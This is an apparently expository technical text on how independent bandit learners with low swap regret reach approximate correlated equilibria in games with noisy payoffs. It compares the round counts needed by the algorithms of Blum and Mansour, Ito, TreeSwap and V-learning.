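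A mediator could draw recommendations from $\bar D$ by picking a round t at random from 1 to T, running fresh copies of the learners up to round t, and recommending the actions they chose in that round. Each recommendation takes about T/2 rounds of simulated play on average. This works for an analyst with a simulator, but commuters experience only one run, and play in that run may look nothing like $\bar D$.

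In Chicken, the distribution of play over many runs can be close to a correlated equilibrium even when some individual histories are not. Suppose that after a few rounds, play settles on (Dare, Swerve), (Swerve, Dare) or (Swerve, Swerve), each with probability 1/3, and stays there. Over many runs, the distribution is very nearly the correlated equilibrium that puts 1/3 on each profile. But in a third of the runs both drivers keep choosing Swerve, and either could gain 0.1 per round by switching to Dare. Those histories are not ε-correlated equilibria for any ε much below 0.1.

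### The history that occurred

*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* states in Theorem 3 that if all players use a suitable bandit learner for long enough, the sequence of action profiles is an ε-CE, "where the expectation is taken" over the payoff tables and the learners' randomness. The proof bounds the expected mean-payoff regret of the actual history. This is close to claim B and stronger than claim A, although the theorem's statement could be read as claim A.

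The argument for a fixed φ no longer works, because the best swap function depends on the history. Later actions depend on earlier draws, and the function that looks best afterwards may be one for which the draws were misleading. Brown deals with this by showing that the draws are close to the averages for all $N^N$ swap functions at once.

Fix a player i and a swap function φ. The luck in round t is the amount by which φ's payoff on the draw exceeded its average. In terms of the list $b^t$ of what each action would have paid, it is

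$$z^t(\varphi) = b^t\big(\varphi(a_i^t)\big) - \bar u_i\big(\varphi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t\big).$$

It lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value given the past is zero because the table is independent of the round's actions. The running total $Z^T(\varphi) = z^1(\varphi) + \dots + z^T(\varphi)$ is therefore a martingale, a sum whose next step averages zero whatever has happened so far. The steps need not be independent, which matters because the learners react to past random payoffs.

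The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far a martingale with bounded steps can stray from zero:

$$\Pr\!\left[\,|Z^T(\varphi)| \ge \tfrac{\varepsilon T}{4}\right] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 T}{32}\right).$$

Suppose now that

$$T \ge \frac{32\,\big(N \log N + \log(8/\varepsilon)\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

with natural logarithms. The right-hand side of the inequality is then at most $\varepsilon/(4N^N)$. There are $N^N$ swap functions, so the probability that any of them strays by $\varepsilon T/4$ is at most ε/4. This last step is a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities.

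With probability at least 1 − ε/4, every swap function's average payoff on the draws is within ε/4 of its average payoff in the mean game. Regret is the difference between two such averages, since "always obey" is itself a swap function, so the average realised-payoff regret and the average mean-payoff regret differ by at most ε/2. Otherwise they differ by at most 1, since both lie between 0 and 1. The expected difference is therefore at most ε/2 + ε/4 = 3ε/4. Brown runs the learner long enough for its expected average regret on the draws to be at most ε/4, so its expected average mean-payoff regret is at most ε.

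For N = 10 and ε = 0.1, the condition on T is

$$32 \times \frac{23.03 + 4.38}{0.01} \approx 87{,}700 \text{ rounds}.$$

There are ten billion swap functions in this case, but checking all of them takes only about six times as many rounds as the 14,000 needed to check one function fixed in advance. In Chicken, which has two actions, checking all the swap functions takes about 18,500 rounds.

These numbers are somewhat pessimistic. Brown bounds the payoffs of φ and of obedience separately and in both directions, but the proof only needs an upper bound on how far mean-payoff regret exceeds realised-payoff regret. Applying the inequality directly to the gain $g^t(\varphi)$, which stays within an interval of length 2, replaces 32 with 8 and log(8/ε) with log(4/ε). The example with ten actions then needs about 21,400 rounds.

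The learner usually needs far more rounds than this to reduce its own regret. Blum and Mansour's bandit learner, which Brown uses, needs on the order of $N^3 \log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for an average regret of ε. With N = 10 and the target ε/4 = 0.025, that is 3.7 million rounds even if the unstated constant is 1. The extra log(1/ε) in Brown's condition therefore matters only if it exceeds $N^3 \log N$. Ignoring constants, this happens when ε is below about 0.004 with two actions, or about $10^{-13}$ with three.

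Dagan, Daskalakis and Fishelson achieve sublinear swap regret in the adversarial bandit setting after only about N rounds, up to logarithmic factors. When ε is a fixed constant, the concentration step alone needs about N log N rounds, so it is no longer negligible.

The same calculation also gives a statement about probability. If

$$T \ge \frac{32\,\big(N \log N + \log(2M/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

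then with probability at least 1 − δ, no player's average mean-payoff regret exceeds its average realised-payoff regret by more than ε/2. If the learners also keep their average realised-payoff regret at or below ε/2 in that run, the history is an ε-CE. Ten players with ten actions each, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 need about 98,000 rounds for this step. The payoff table of that game has ten billion profiles, but the number of players enters only through a logarithm, because each player compares only its own N actions.

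### Maximum inside or outside the expectation

Claims A and B need different guarantees from the learner. The two guarantees look alike:

$$\max_{\varphi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^t(\varphi)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\varphi}\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^t(\varphi)\right].$$

The left side uses a single swap function, chosen to do well on average over all reruns, while the right side uses the best swap function for each run. In the Chicken example with three resting places, the left side is about zero because the average distribution is an equilibrium. With average payoffs, the right side is about 0.033 for each driver, since each could gain 0.1 in a third of the runs. With noisy payoffs, it is even larger in short runs, because the function that looks best in hindsight may only have been lucky. Coin-flip lower bounds on swap regret use this effect.

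A bound on the left side is enough for claim A. Brown's proof of Theorem 3 starts from a bound on the right side and cites Blum and Mansour for it. But the bandit theorem in the journal version of Blum and Mansour's paper bounds only the left side. It compares the learner's expected payoff with the expected payoff under each fixed swap function, so the maximum is outside the expectation. The theorem therefore implies claim A directly, but Theorem 3 needs a learner with a stronger guarantee.

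*A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* (Ito) improves the bandit bound to order $N\sqrt{T}$, again with the maximum outside the expectation. Its lower bound has the maximum inside the expectation, so the two results bound different quantities and the remaining gap is not simply the difference between them.

Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, also put the maximum outside the expectation, and they assume an oblivious adversary, which fixes all payoffs in advance. Their bound as stated does not cover even claim A, because opponents who learn react to a player's past actions. Kontogiannis and colleagues note that Dagan and colleagues prove the version with the maximum inside.

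The most convenient guarantee for claim B comes from Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*. Their bound holds with high probability for the single run, with the best swap function chosen afterwards. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates it in a simple form. With probability at least 1 − 3p, the swap regret over T rounds is at most

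$$10\sqrt{N^2\, T \log(N^2/p)}.$$

This theorem also makes Brown's martingale step for the payoffs unnecessary. The learner updates on the noisy payoffs it observes, but the theorem measures its regret using each round's average payoffs. This works because a bandit learner never sees the payoffs of the actions it did not play, so it already has to rely on estimates. It divides the observed payoff by (roughly) the probability of having played that action and sets the estimates for the other actions to zero. These estimates can be far off in any one round but are approximately right on average. The proof already has to control their errors over time, and payoff noise only makes the estimates vary a little more without changing their average.

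This theorem measures regret using the probabilities with which the learner chose its actions, not the actions it drew. The resulting equilibrium is therefore the average of the players' joint mixed strategies, as in Barakat's extension of the classical argument. To get the same result for the empirical distribution of the actions played, one can apply Azuma–Hoeffding and the union bound again, this time to the players' random choices instead of the payoff tables. This takes about $N \log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the same order as before.

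Theorem 3 is easy to repair by using a learner whose guarantee holds for a single run, since every later step of the proof then holds. Brown remarks that the results hold for any learner with low swap regret, not just Blum and Mansour's.

### Restarts and value estimates

An expected regret of ε still allows some runs to go badly. Brown's Corollary 3.1 turns the expectation into a probability by restarting. All players run the learner for a block of B(ε/8, N) rounds, the number that Theorem 3 requires for an expected regret of ε/2. Then they all forget everything and start again. After

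$$K = \frac{2\log(5M/\delta)}{\eta^2}$$

blocks, the whole record is an (ε/2 + η/2)-CE with probability at least 1 − δ/5.

The swap regret of the whole record is at most the sum of the swap regrets of the blocks, because each block in the sum may use its own best swap function. The blocks are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality, each player's average swap regret over the blocks is within η/2 of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ/(5M).

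Restarting takes many rounds. With two players, δ = 0.05 and ε = η = 0.1, the corollary requires 1,060 blocks, each millions of rounds long if the players use Blum and Mansour's learner with ten actions. A learner with a high-probability guarantee needs no restarts, and its bound depends only logarithmically on the failure probability.

But restarts have a second advantage, which is that they make claim A sufficient. A record of many independent blocks is a large sample of reruns, so it comes close to the distribution $\bar D$ itself. Suppose the learner guarantees only that each fixed swap function gains at most ε on average over reruns. For one function, the average gain over K blocks exceeds ε + η with probability at most $\exp(-K\eta^2/2)$. A union bound over all players and swap functions shows that

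$$K \ge \frac{2\,\big(N\log N + \log(M/\delta)\big)}{\eta^2}$$

blocks make the record an (ε + η)-CE with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten actions and the same allowance of 0.05 for sampling error, this is about twenty times as many blocks as in Brown's version. So Blum and Mansour's theorem, with its maximum outside, does lead to an equilibrium in the actual record, though slowly. In the Chicken example, about a third of the blocks would settle on (Swerve, Swerve), and over the whole record the other blocks would make up for them.

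The corollary also gives each player an estimate of what the game is worth to it, namely its average payoff over all the blocks. With probability at least 1 − 2δ/5, every player's average is within η/2 of its expected value. A player only has to keep a running average to compute this estimate.

Brown needs these estimates for multi-stage (stochastic) games, where a player's payoff includes the value of the next state. The next state depends partly on chance, so every state at every step is a one-shot game with noisy payoffs, even if the immediate payoffs are fixed. Brown's first algorithm, BILL (Backward-Inductive Local Learning), starts at the last step, which has no next state. It runs the learners there with restarts and records each player's average payoff in a state as that state's value. Then it moves one step back, adds these values to the payoffs and repeats the process. BILL runs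 in polynomial time, but it must be able to start play in any state.

Players who can only play the game from the beginning use PLL (Parallel Local Learning), the algorithm described earlier whose number of batches can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Brown could not give each player a learner with low regret for the whole game, because the same paper proves that when payoffs and transitions are both adversarial, low regret against the best policy is computationally intractable even with three steps, under a standard assumption. Jin and colleagues show that V-learning avoids the exponential growth in batches. If all players use it, about $H^5 S N^2/\varepsilon^2$ plays of a game with S states and H steps are enough for a correlated equilibrium, up to logarithmic factors. In a game with 100 states, going from five steps to six multiplies this number by 2.5 and the limit on PLL's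 batches by about 100. Jin and colleagues add that random payoffs need no separate treatment, since the random transitions are harder to learn than the payoffs.

### Noise that breaks the assumptions

The proofs use less than full independence. They need the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and they need every profile to have the same average payoff in every round, given the past and the actions just chosen:

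$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(a, \theta^t) \mid \text{past},\, a^t\big] = \bar u_i(a) \quad \text{for every profile } a.$$

The same argument works if the noise is larger in some weeks than in others, as long as the average payoffs stay the same.

When the average payoffs change over time, the martingale step still works if one compares each draw with that round's average. The history of play then has low regret against the sequence of average payoff tables, but it need not be an equilibrium of the game with the long-run average payoffs, or of any other single game. Suppose road A has a payoff of 1 in the first half of the year and 0 in the second, while road B has a payoff of 0 and then 0.5. A driver who takes A in the first half and B in the second has no swap regret. But over the year A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.25, so in the game with those payoffs the driver would gain 0.125 by replacing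 B with A.

Some changes over time are harmless. In Brown's "single-controller" games, only one player affects which state comes next. As that player learns, the chance of reaching each state shifts, but the payoffs within each state keep the same distribution. Brown proves that the other players can still keep their regret low by running a separate learner in each state.

The martingale step fails when payoffs are serially dependent. Suppose a road pays 1 when clear and 0 when blocked, each day's condition lasts into the next day with probability 0.9, and a train always pays 0.2. The road is clear half the time in the long run, so it pays 0.5 in the game with long-run average payoffs, and the only equilibrium of that game is to drive every day. Consider a driver who takes the road until it is blocked, then takes the train for two days before trying the road again. The road is clear with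 probability 0.10 on the first train day and 0.18 on the second, so driving on those days would have paid less on average than the train. Over a long period the driver has essentially no swap regret and earns 0.52 per day, against 0.50 for always driving, despite regularly taking the train.

The driver takes the train on 37 per cent of days, though. Judged by the long-run averages, replacing the train with the road would gain 0.11 per day, and this gap does not close with more play. The driver is acting sensibly, and the mean game is a poor description of the situation.

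Heavy-tailed payoffs, where rare results are enormous, cause trouble earlier, because the learners' guarantees assume payoffs between 0 and 1. If payoffs have a known upper limit R, players can divide by it. An error of ε then becomes ε/R, so the number of rounds grows with R², and a limit of 100 requires 10,000 times as many rounds as a limit of 1. If payoffs have no upper limit, players cannot rescale them this way.

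The step from draws to averages also takes more rounds if each payoff is only known to have a standard deviation of at most σ, because Azuma–Hoeffding does not apply. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the N² possible replacements of one action by another, shows that $64N^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^3$ rounds are enough. For N = 10, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 (the standard deviation of a fair coin that pays 0 or 1), this is 1.6 million rounds, compared with 87,700 for bounded payoffs.

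If we cap every payoff at 1 before passing it to the learners, they find an equilibrium of a different game. Suppose one action gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.5. The first action's average payoff is 1, but capping lowers it to 0.1, so a player with low regret on the capped payoffs will avoid the better action.

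## How many rounds independent learners need

An independent learner sees only its own actions and payoffs. Low swap regret for every player leads to an ε-CE of the mean game, so the number of rounds needed depends on how fast a single bandit learner can lower its swap regret against an adaptive adversary. The best known bounds grow with the square of the number of actions N, or roughly linearly in N if ε can be large, and only logarithmically with the number of players.

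### One copy for each action

Blum and Mansour build a swap-regret learner out of external-regret learners. A swap function has a separate instruction for each action, so they run N copies of the external-regret learner and assign one action to each. Copy c learns what to play in place of c. A round has four steps:

1. Every copy c proposes a probability distribution $q_c$ over the N actions.
2. The player finds a distribution p such that $p(a) = \sum_c p(c)\, q_c(a)$ for every action a.
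3. The player draws an action from p and receives a payoff.
4. The player passes the payoff to every copy, scaled by p(c) for copy c.

The second step treats the proposals as a Markov chain, a random process whose next position depends only on its current one. The chain moves from action c to action a with probability $q_c(a)$. The distribution p is stationary, meaning that if the chain's current position has distribution p, so does its next one. Every chain of this kind has a stationary distribution, and a computer can find one in roughly N² steps.

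Suppose that in Chicken the copy for Dare proposes Dare with probability 0.7, and the copy for Swerve proposes Dare with probability 0.2. The stationary distribution puts 0.4 on Dare and 0.6 on Swerve, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Stationarity lets us read the player's choice in two ways. The player can draw an action from p, or draw a copy from p and then follow that copy's proposal, and the chance of each action is the same. Let b(a) be what action a would pay in this round. The average gain from a swap function φ is then

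$$\sum_c p(c)\, b(\varphi(c)) - \sum_a p(a)\, b(a) = \sum_c p(c)\Big[b(\varphi(c)) - \sum_a q_c(a)\, b(a)\Big].$$

The term for copy c is how much more that copy would have earned by proposing φ(c) with probability 1, on payoffs scaled by p(c). Summed over the rounds, these terms equal the copy's external regret against the fixed action φ(c). The player's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of N external regrets, each of which the corresponding copy keeps small.

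With bandit feedback, the player replaces b(a) with the importance-weighted estimates described earlier, which divide the observed payoff by the probability of the action played. If the driver above Swerves and wins, the estimate for Swerve is 1/0.6 = 1.67. The copy for Swerve receives 0.6 × 1.67 = 1, and the copy for Dare receives 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67. Both receive zero for Dare. So the copy for Dare also learns from rounds in which the driver Swerved.

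A standard bandit learner has external regret of at most order √(NT log N) over T rounds. Summing this bound over N copies of the learner gives a swap regret of at most order N√(NT log N).

### Updating one copy at a time

Ito changes the last two steps. The player draws one of the N copies, c, from p, draws an action from c's proposal, and uses the payoff to update only c.

In the Chicken example, the player picks the copy for Dare and then Swerves with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The player picks the copy for Swerve and then Dares with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. These probabilities are equal, so the player still Dares 40 per cent of the time.

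Each copy now faces an ordinary bandit problem, made up of the rounds in which the player picked it. Let R(T) be the most external regret that the underlying learner can have in T rounds, and let $T_c$ be the number of rounds given to copy c. The swap regret is then at most the sum of the $R(T_c)$. For a concave function such as a square root, this sum is largest when all the copies get equal shares, so

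$$\text{swap regret} \le N \cdot R(T/N).$$

Some bandit learners have external regret of order √(TN), without the logarithm. With such a learner, Ito's bound is N × √((T/N) × N) = N√T. Blum and Mansour's bound counts all T rounds for each of the N copies, whereas Ito's counts only each copy's share of the rounds. Ito's method also needs less computation per round, since only one copy has to update.

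The same formula works with full information, where R(T) is of order √(T log N) and the swap regret is of order √(TN log N). This swap regret is the best possible in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

### Learners that update rarely

Another approach starts from the fact that swap functions gain from changes in the player's behaviour. If the player keeps the same distribution p throughout a block of rounds, then

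$$\sum_a p(a) \sum_t b^t(\varphi(a)) \le \max_c \sum_t b^t(c),$$

because the left side is a weighted average of the totals that individual actions would have earned. Kontogiannis and colleagues use this fact to explain why it helps to update rarely. Within the block, no swap function beats the best single action, so low external regret is enough. But a player who never updates cannot learn.

*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) presents the algorithm TreeSwap, which combines learners that update at different speeds. With L levels and $T = B^L$ rounds, level 1 has one learner that runs for the whole game and updates B times. Level 2 has B learners that run one after another, each for T/B rounds with B updates. The pattern continues down to level L, where the learners update every round. In each round, the player uses the average of the L active learners'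 current distributions.

Let $S_h$ be the average payoff from playing the best fixed action in each block of level h, where a block is the lifetime of one learner. Let $G_h$ be the average payoff of the level-h learners themselves. Low external regret means that $S_h - G_h$ is at most some small ε′. A level-h learner keeps its distribution fixed for the length of a level-(h+1) block, so applying a swap function to its actions earns at most $S_{h+1}$. The average swap regret is therefore at most

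$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{h=1}^{L}(S_{h+1} - G_h) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{h=1}^{L}(S_h - G_h) + \frac{S_{L+1} - S_1}{L} \le \varepsilon' + \frac{1}{L}.$$

With full information, about log N/ε² updates are enough for each learner and about 1/ε levels are enough for the second term, which gives roughly (log N/ε²)^(1/ε) rounds. This bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, but it is exponential in 1/ε. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, from May 2026, still gives a bound of this form, (log N)^Õ(1/ε), for full information.

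These full-information bounds apply to the regret of the player's probabilities over actions. A player who has to choose a single action each round needs at least about N/ε² rounds, even with full information.

BanditTreeSwap is the bandit version of TreeSwap. In each round, the player picks one of the levels at random, plays an action from its distribution, and saves the payoff for that level's learner. Between updates, each learner collects on the order of N payoffs (divided by the number of levels), enough to estimate the payoffs of all N actions at once. BanditTreeSwap therefore needs about N times as many rounds as TreeSwap, or N × (log N/ε)^O(1/ε).

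For a fixed ε, this number of rounds is within logarithmic factors of what a full-information player needs when it must choose single actions. For external regret, by contrast, bandit feedback raises the number of rounds from about log N to about N.

Dagan and colleagues prove the bandit theorem for an oblivious adversary, but write that their techniques extend, with more cumbersome notation, to the adaptive adversary that games require.

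### The rates side by side

The table gives the order of each bound. The last two columns set every hidden constant to 1, so they are useful for comparing the learners but do not predict how long play would take. Jin and colleagues' bound is for V-learning in a one-shot game, and Stoltz's is from a 2005 thesis.

| Learner | Swap regret after T rounds | Rounds for average regret ε | N = 10, ε = 0.1 | N = 1,000, ε = 0.1 |
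|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour | N√(NT log N) | N³ log N/ε² | 230,000 | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Stoltz (exponential time) | N√(T log N) | N² log N/ε² | 23,000 | 7 × 10⁸ |
| Jin and colleagues | N√(T log N) | N² log N/ε² | 23,000 | 7 × 10⁸ |
| Ito | N√T | N²/ε² | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| BanditTreeSwap | εT, once T is large enough | N(log N/ε)^O(1/ε) | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Stoltz's learner takes time exponential in N in every round, so it is impractical beyond a few actions. The others run in polynomial time.

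The number of rounds BanditTreeSwap needs grows the slowest with N but by far the fastest as ε shrinks. With the constant in its exponent set to 1, it needs fewer rounds than Ito's learner for any number of actions at ε = 0.5, only above about 460,000 actions at ε = 0.25, and only above about 5 × 10²⁵ actions at ε = 0.1.

This comparison still understates how many rounds BanditTreeSwap needs. The proof gives each learner at least log¹²N/ε⁶ updates, ignoring another constant. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.5, that is 7.6 × 10¹¹ updates, and the whole run takes at least 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 4 million under Ito's bound. The proof uses Jin and colleagues' learner whenever N² log N/ε² rounds are available, and needs BanditTreeSwap only when ε is larger than about 1/log N. BanditTreeSwap shows that the number of rounds need not grow as fast as N² when ε is fixed, but it is not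 practical for games of ordinary size.

### What noise adds

Payoff noise affects a bandit learner through the importance-weighted estimates. Suppose a player chooses an action with probability p, and its payoff X averages μ. The estimate is X/p if the player chooses the action and 0 otherwise, so its average is p × μ/p = μ, with or without noise. Its second moment, the average of its square, is

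$$p \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{X^2}{p^2}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{p}.$$

The second moment is μ²/p for a fixed payoff and μ/p for a win-or-lose payoff, which is always 0 or 1, so X² = X. Any other payoff between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a second moment between these two values, and none can exceed 1/p. The table uses p = 0.1.

| Average payoff μ | Sure payoff, μ²/p | Win-or-lose payoff, μ/p | Upper limit, 1/p |
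|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |

Noise doubles the second moment when μ = 0.5 and multiplies it by five when μ = 0.2. But the worst-case guarantee does not change, because the proofs already allow for a second moment as large as 1/p, which an adversary could reach with a sure payoff of 1.

Consider a learner that uses exponential weights, a rule that gives each action a probability that falls exponentially with its estimated losses. These learners usually work with the shortfall 1 − X. The formulas above hold for shortfalls too, with the average shortfall in place of μ. For an action that pays 0.2 on average, noise raises the second moment of the estimated shortfall only from 0.64/p to 0.8/p. If Y is the shortfall and η the learning rate, the expected external regret is at most

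$$\frac{\log N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a p^t(a) \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^t(a)^2]}{p^t(a)} \;\le\; \frac{\log N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N T}{2}.$$

The probabilities cancel, so each action contributes at most 1 per round, even if it is rarely played. The best choice of η gives the bound √(2NT log N).

The same calculation improves the analysis of Blum and Mansour's learner when its copies use exponential weights. Copy c proposes action a with probability $q_c(a)$ and receives the estimate scaled by p(c), so its contribution in a round is at most

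$$\sum_a q_c(a)\,\frac{p(c)^2}{p(a)} \le N\,p(c), \quad \text{because } p(a) \ge p(c)\,q_c(a).$$

Summed over all copies, this is N, the same as for a single learner. The total is then N log N/η + ηNT/2, and the best η gives N√(2T log N), which matches Stoltz's rate in polynomial time. The extra factor of √N in the original bound came from assuming the worst case for every copy in every round.

However, a single estimate can be very large when p is small. Exp3Multi, the learner inside BanditTreeSwap, reduces this problem by adding a small constant γ to the denominator, which gives (1 − X)/(p + γ). If p and γ are both 0.01, the largest possible estimate falls from 100 to 50, and the average estimate is half the true shortfall. Rarely played actions then look better than they are, so the learner tries them more often. With this change, the learner has a regret bound that holds with high probability,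 which plain exponential weights lacks.

Win-or-lose noise is the hardest case for these bounds, because no payoff between 0 and 1 has a larger second moment than a win-or-lose payoff with the same average. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* that a player can turn any other game into a win-or-lose game by replacing each payoff x with a random draw that gives 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. The averages do not change, so a learner that works for win-or-lose payoffs works for all payoffs between 0 and 1.

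### From the learner's bound to a single record

Brown's step from realised payoffs to mean payoffs needs on the order of N log N/ε² rounds. Blum and Mansour's learner needs about N² times as many, the learners of Stoltz and of Jin and colleagues N times as many, and Ito's N/log N times as many. For large N, the learner's own regret therefore accounts for most of the rounds needed in all these cases.

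In small games the constants can reverse this. With the sharper constant from the martingale argument, the step takes about 8N log N/ε² rounds, which exceeds N²/ε² when there are fewer than about 26 actions. Real learners probably have constants larger than 1, so the true crossover is likely lower.

For a fixed ε, the two round requirements are of similar size with BanditTreeSwap. The algorithm's regret bound already contains a term √(TN log(NT)), which accounts for the difference between regret on the sampled actions and regret on the probabilities they were drawn from, for all $N^N$ swap functions at once. The step to mean payoffs adds a term of the same order, so noise changes this part of the bound only by a constant factor. If someone found a bandit learner that needed only N log N/ε² rounds, the same would be true at every ε.

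Ito's guarantee needs one more step before it applies to a single record, because the proof replaces φ applied to the action played with φ applied to the copy chosen. The two have the same distribution in every round but often differ, as they do in 24 per cent of rounds in the Chicken example.

For a fixed φ, the difference between the two payoffs has mean zero given the past, so its running total is a martingale. By Azuma–Hoeffding and a union bound over the swap functions, with high probability this total is at most of order √(TN log N) for all φ at once, which is smaller than N√T when N is large. If the copies' external-regret bounds also hold with high probability, as they do for Exp3-type learners with the extra γ, the swap regret of the actual record is of order N√T up to logarithmic factors.

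The players cannot always shorten the record of play afterwards. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026) prove in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that in some two-player games every ε-CE gives positive probability to at least about log²N/ε⁴ different profiles. Earlier work showed that this many are always enough. A CCE needs only about log N/ε² profiles. The hard games in the proof are random tables of wins and losses in which one player wins whenever the other loses.

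In these games, a list of the few most common profiles is not an approximate equilibrium. The theorem assumes that ε is at least of order √(log N)/N^(1/8). If the constant is 1, this bound is about 0.17 even with a trillion actions. In that range, log²N/ε⁴ is far smaller than N log N/ε², so short equilibria exist, but bandit learners need many more rounds to find one.

### Many players

With M players, all the learners run at the same time, so each round gives every player one observation. Jin and colleagues' bound holds for one player with probability at least 1 − 3p. Setting p = δ/(3M) makes it hold for all M players with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of rounds is

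$$T = \frac{100\,N^2 \log(3MN^2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ten actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, two players need 9.4 million rounds and a hundred players need 13.3 million, although the payoff table for a hundred players has 10¹⁰⁰ profiles.

Foster and colleagues reach polynomial bounds by a different route. They study a central program that chooses every player's action, sees all the actions and payoffs, and finally outputs a distribution over profiles. Their error measure is the sum of what all the players could gain by deviating. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, it is at most

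$$\sqrt{\frac{M^4 N^2}{T}} \;\text{ for CE}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{M^3 \cdot MN}{T}} \;\text{ for CCE}.$$

Both come from one general bound. If each player has a set Φ of possible deviations, the error after T rounds is at most of order

$$M \cdot \min_{\gamma > 0}\left\{\frac{M \cdot MN}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{T}\log\frac{M|\Phi|}{\delta}\right\},$$

where γ is now a free parameter that balances the two terms. The first term is the cost of exploring, and it contains MN, the total number of actions of all the players. The second term depends on the logarithm of the number of deviations. A player has N constant deviations, with logarithm log N, and $N^N$ swap functions, with logarithm N log N. This is why the CE bound has one more factor of N inside the square root.

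Neither bound is exponential in M, because the algorithm doesn't have to estimate the whole payoff table. For each player, it only needs to know the payoffs of that player's N actions against the others' current play and rule out that player's own deviations. It doesn't need to distinguish between profiles of the other players that give these actions the same payoffs. The independent learners need few rounds for the same reason.

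In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, players must randomise independently, but their actions in the record of play are usually correlated. Foster and colleagues' bound for Nash equilibrium relies on estimating the whole game and has an error of order √(N × N^M/T). For ten players with ten actions each and ε = 0.1, it gives about 10¹³ rounds, compared with about 10⁸ for the CE bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. Some exponential dependence on M is unavoidable for Nash equilibrium.

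The bound for independent learners is better than the central one when there are many players. As the number of players M rises from two to a hundred, M⁴ grows by a factor of 6.25 million, while the independent learners' bound grows by about 40 per cent. The bounds differ partly because Foster and colleagues bound the sum of the gains, which can be M times the largest one. They also designed their method for a much wider class of problems, including games with several stages and games with continuous actions. A central program can simulate independent learners, so the central problem cannot be harder, and the larger bound comes from the general method of proof.

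### Action sets with structure

A bound of N² is too large to be useful when an action is a combination of many choices. For example, a route is a set of roads, and a city has far more routes than roads. In a combinatorial bandit problem, the player chooses up to m of d elements, and its payoff is the sum of their rewards. It sees only this total, as a commuter might know how long the whole journey took but not the delay on each road. Choosing 10 elements out of 50 gives about ten billion possible actions.

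The algorithm of Kontogiannis and colleagues has swap regret of order T log(d log T)/log T against an oblivious adversary, and this bound does not depend on the number of combinations. Like TreeSwap, the algorithm mixes several learners that update at different speeds.

The player uses each total payoff x to estimate the reward of every element. The chosen combination is a vector A of zeros and ones, and Σ is the average of $AA^\top$ under the player's current distribution. The estimate is $x\,\Sigma^{+}A$, where $\Sigma^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix. When the player can choose only one element, Σ has the elements' probabilities on its diagonal, so the estimate is x/p for the chosen element, where p is its probability, and zero for the rest. Every learner uses every estimate, whereas BanditTreeSwap gives each payoff to only one level.

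For many problems, including shortest paths, spanning trees and permutations, each round takes time polynomial in m and d.

The new learner's average regret falls only about as fast as 1/log T, so whether it needs fewer rounds than Ito's depends on ε. If each action is a choice of 10 elements out of 50, there are about ten billion actions. With all constants set to 1, the new learner needs about 400,000 rounds for ε = 0.5, and Ito's needs 4 × 10²⁰. For ε = 0.1, the new learner needs about 10³⁶ rounds and Ito's about 10²². Ito's bound is better at the finer accuracy even with this many actions, but its learner would have to keep ten billion copies in memory.

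The improvement relies on the payoffs adding up over elements. If the N actions have unrelated payoffs, a bandit learner has to try each one, so the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to N. For that case, Kontogiannis and colleagues' February 2026 comparison lists no bandit rate better than Ito's N√T for small ε or BanditTreeSwap's for large ε. Ito left open whether N√T is the best possible when ε is small, and the known lower bound, √(TN log N), is smaller by a factor of √(N/log N).

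## Estimating the payoff table first

Independent learners never see the full payoff table. Players could instead estimate it by playing every action profile many times and averaging the noisy payoffs, then compute a CE of the estimated table. With ten actions each, two or three players need fewer rounds this way than the bound for independent learners. Four or more players need more rounds than the bound, and with ten players the method is impractical because there are 10^10 action profiles to play.

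### The linear program and the number of draws

The players play each profile a n times, and $\hat u_i(a)$ is player i's average payoff over those rounds. A linear program then looks for probabilities D(a) such that

$$
\begin{aligned}
& D(a) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every profile } a, \qquad \sum_a D(a) = 1, \\
& \sum_{a_{-i}} D(b, a_{-i})\big[\hat u_i(c, a_{-i}) - \hat u_i(b, a_{-i})\big] \le 0 \ \text{ for every player } i \text{ and all actions } b \ne c.
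\end{aligned}
$$

The last line means that, under the estimated payoffs, a player told to play b would not gain by playing c. The program has $N^M$ unknowns and MN(N − 1) of these incentive constraints. With ten actions per player, that is 100 unknowns and 180 constraints for two players, and 100,000 unknowns and 450 constraints for five.

Any solution is an exact CE of the estimated game. If every estimate is within η of the true average, it is also a 2η-CE of the mean game. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of draws this takes. For n independent payoffs between 0 and 1,

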